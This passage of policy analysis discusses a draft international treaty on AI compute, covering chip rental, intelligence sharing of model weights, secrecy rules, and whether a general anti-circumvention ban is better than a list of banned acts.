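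Renting out chips at declared sites and selling access to existing models would remain lawful, so the clause would not affect most customers, including companies that want an AI system to answer their post. It would not satisfy governments that see the whole scheme as "AI protectionism", a complaint recorded in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The clause lets a country without chips of its own rent computing from the parties, but the parties decide the terms. Giving such countries elected seats on the council would address this complaint better than any change to the wording.

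Intelligence sharing between allies raises a more specific problem. Suppose A's agency uses a large model to translate intercepted messages and sends the translations to C. The translations are not on the list, so A may go on sharing them. If A sends C the model itself, it has transferred weights and needs an exemption in Annex 3. The agencies might not want to disclose even that such an arrangement exists. Annex 3 could have a confidential part that only the council sees, but parties outside the council would then have to take some exemptions on trust.

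Secrecy could also make it harder for A to defend itself. Under the "third party rule", an agency that receives another's secrets may not pass them on without permission. A might know from an ally that a suspicious shipment was harmless but be unable to tell the council. The council could allow A more than five days to obtain permission, but it should not treat a claim of secrecy as an answer, because any accused government could then make one to avoid explaining itself.

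The objection about vagueness concerns the general ban. A hostile government could accuse A of circumvention every time it sold a server to a neighbour. Semenov tried to use a proposed ban this way in 1975, against American aircraft in Europe. Paragraph 8 makes this harder by requiring the accuser to name a limit and an arrangement, but a government could still make many such complaints. The council could refuse to hear a repeated complaint without new evidence.

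A company's lawyers may also advise it to refuse any customer who might cause a complaint. To reduce that risk, paragraph 2 prohibits companies and individuals only from the listed acts. The general ban binds only governments, so no engineer could go to prison for breaching a ban that rests on a word as uncertain as "circumvent".

Some drafters would argue that the general ban is not worth the trouble and that a longer list would do. Their case is stronger for chips than for software. A new type of chip has to be made in one of a few factories before anyone can use it, which gives the treaty body time to update the list, whereas a new training method can spread in an afternoon. If governments rejected a general ban for the whole treaty, they could keep it for weights, code and research, and rely on the list for hardware.
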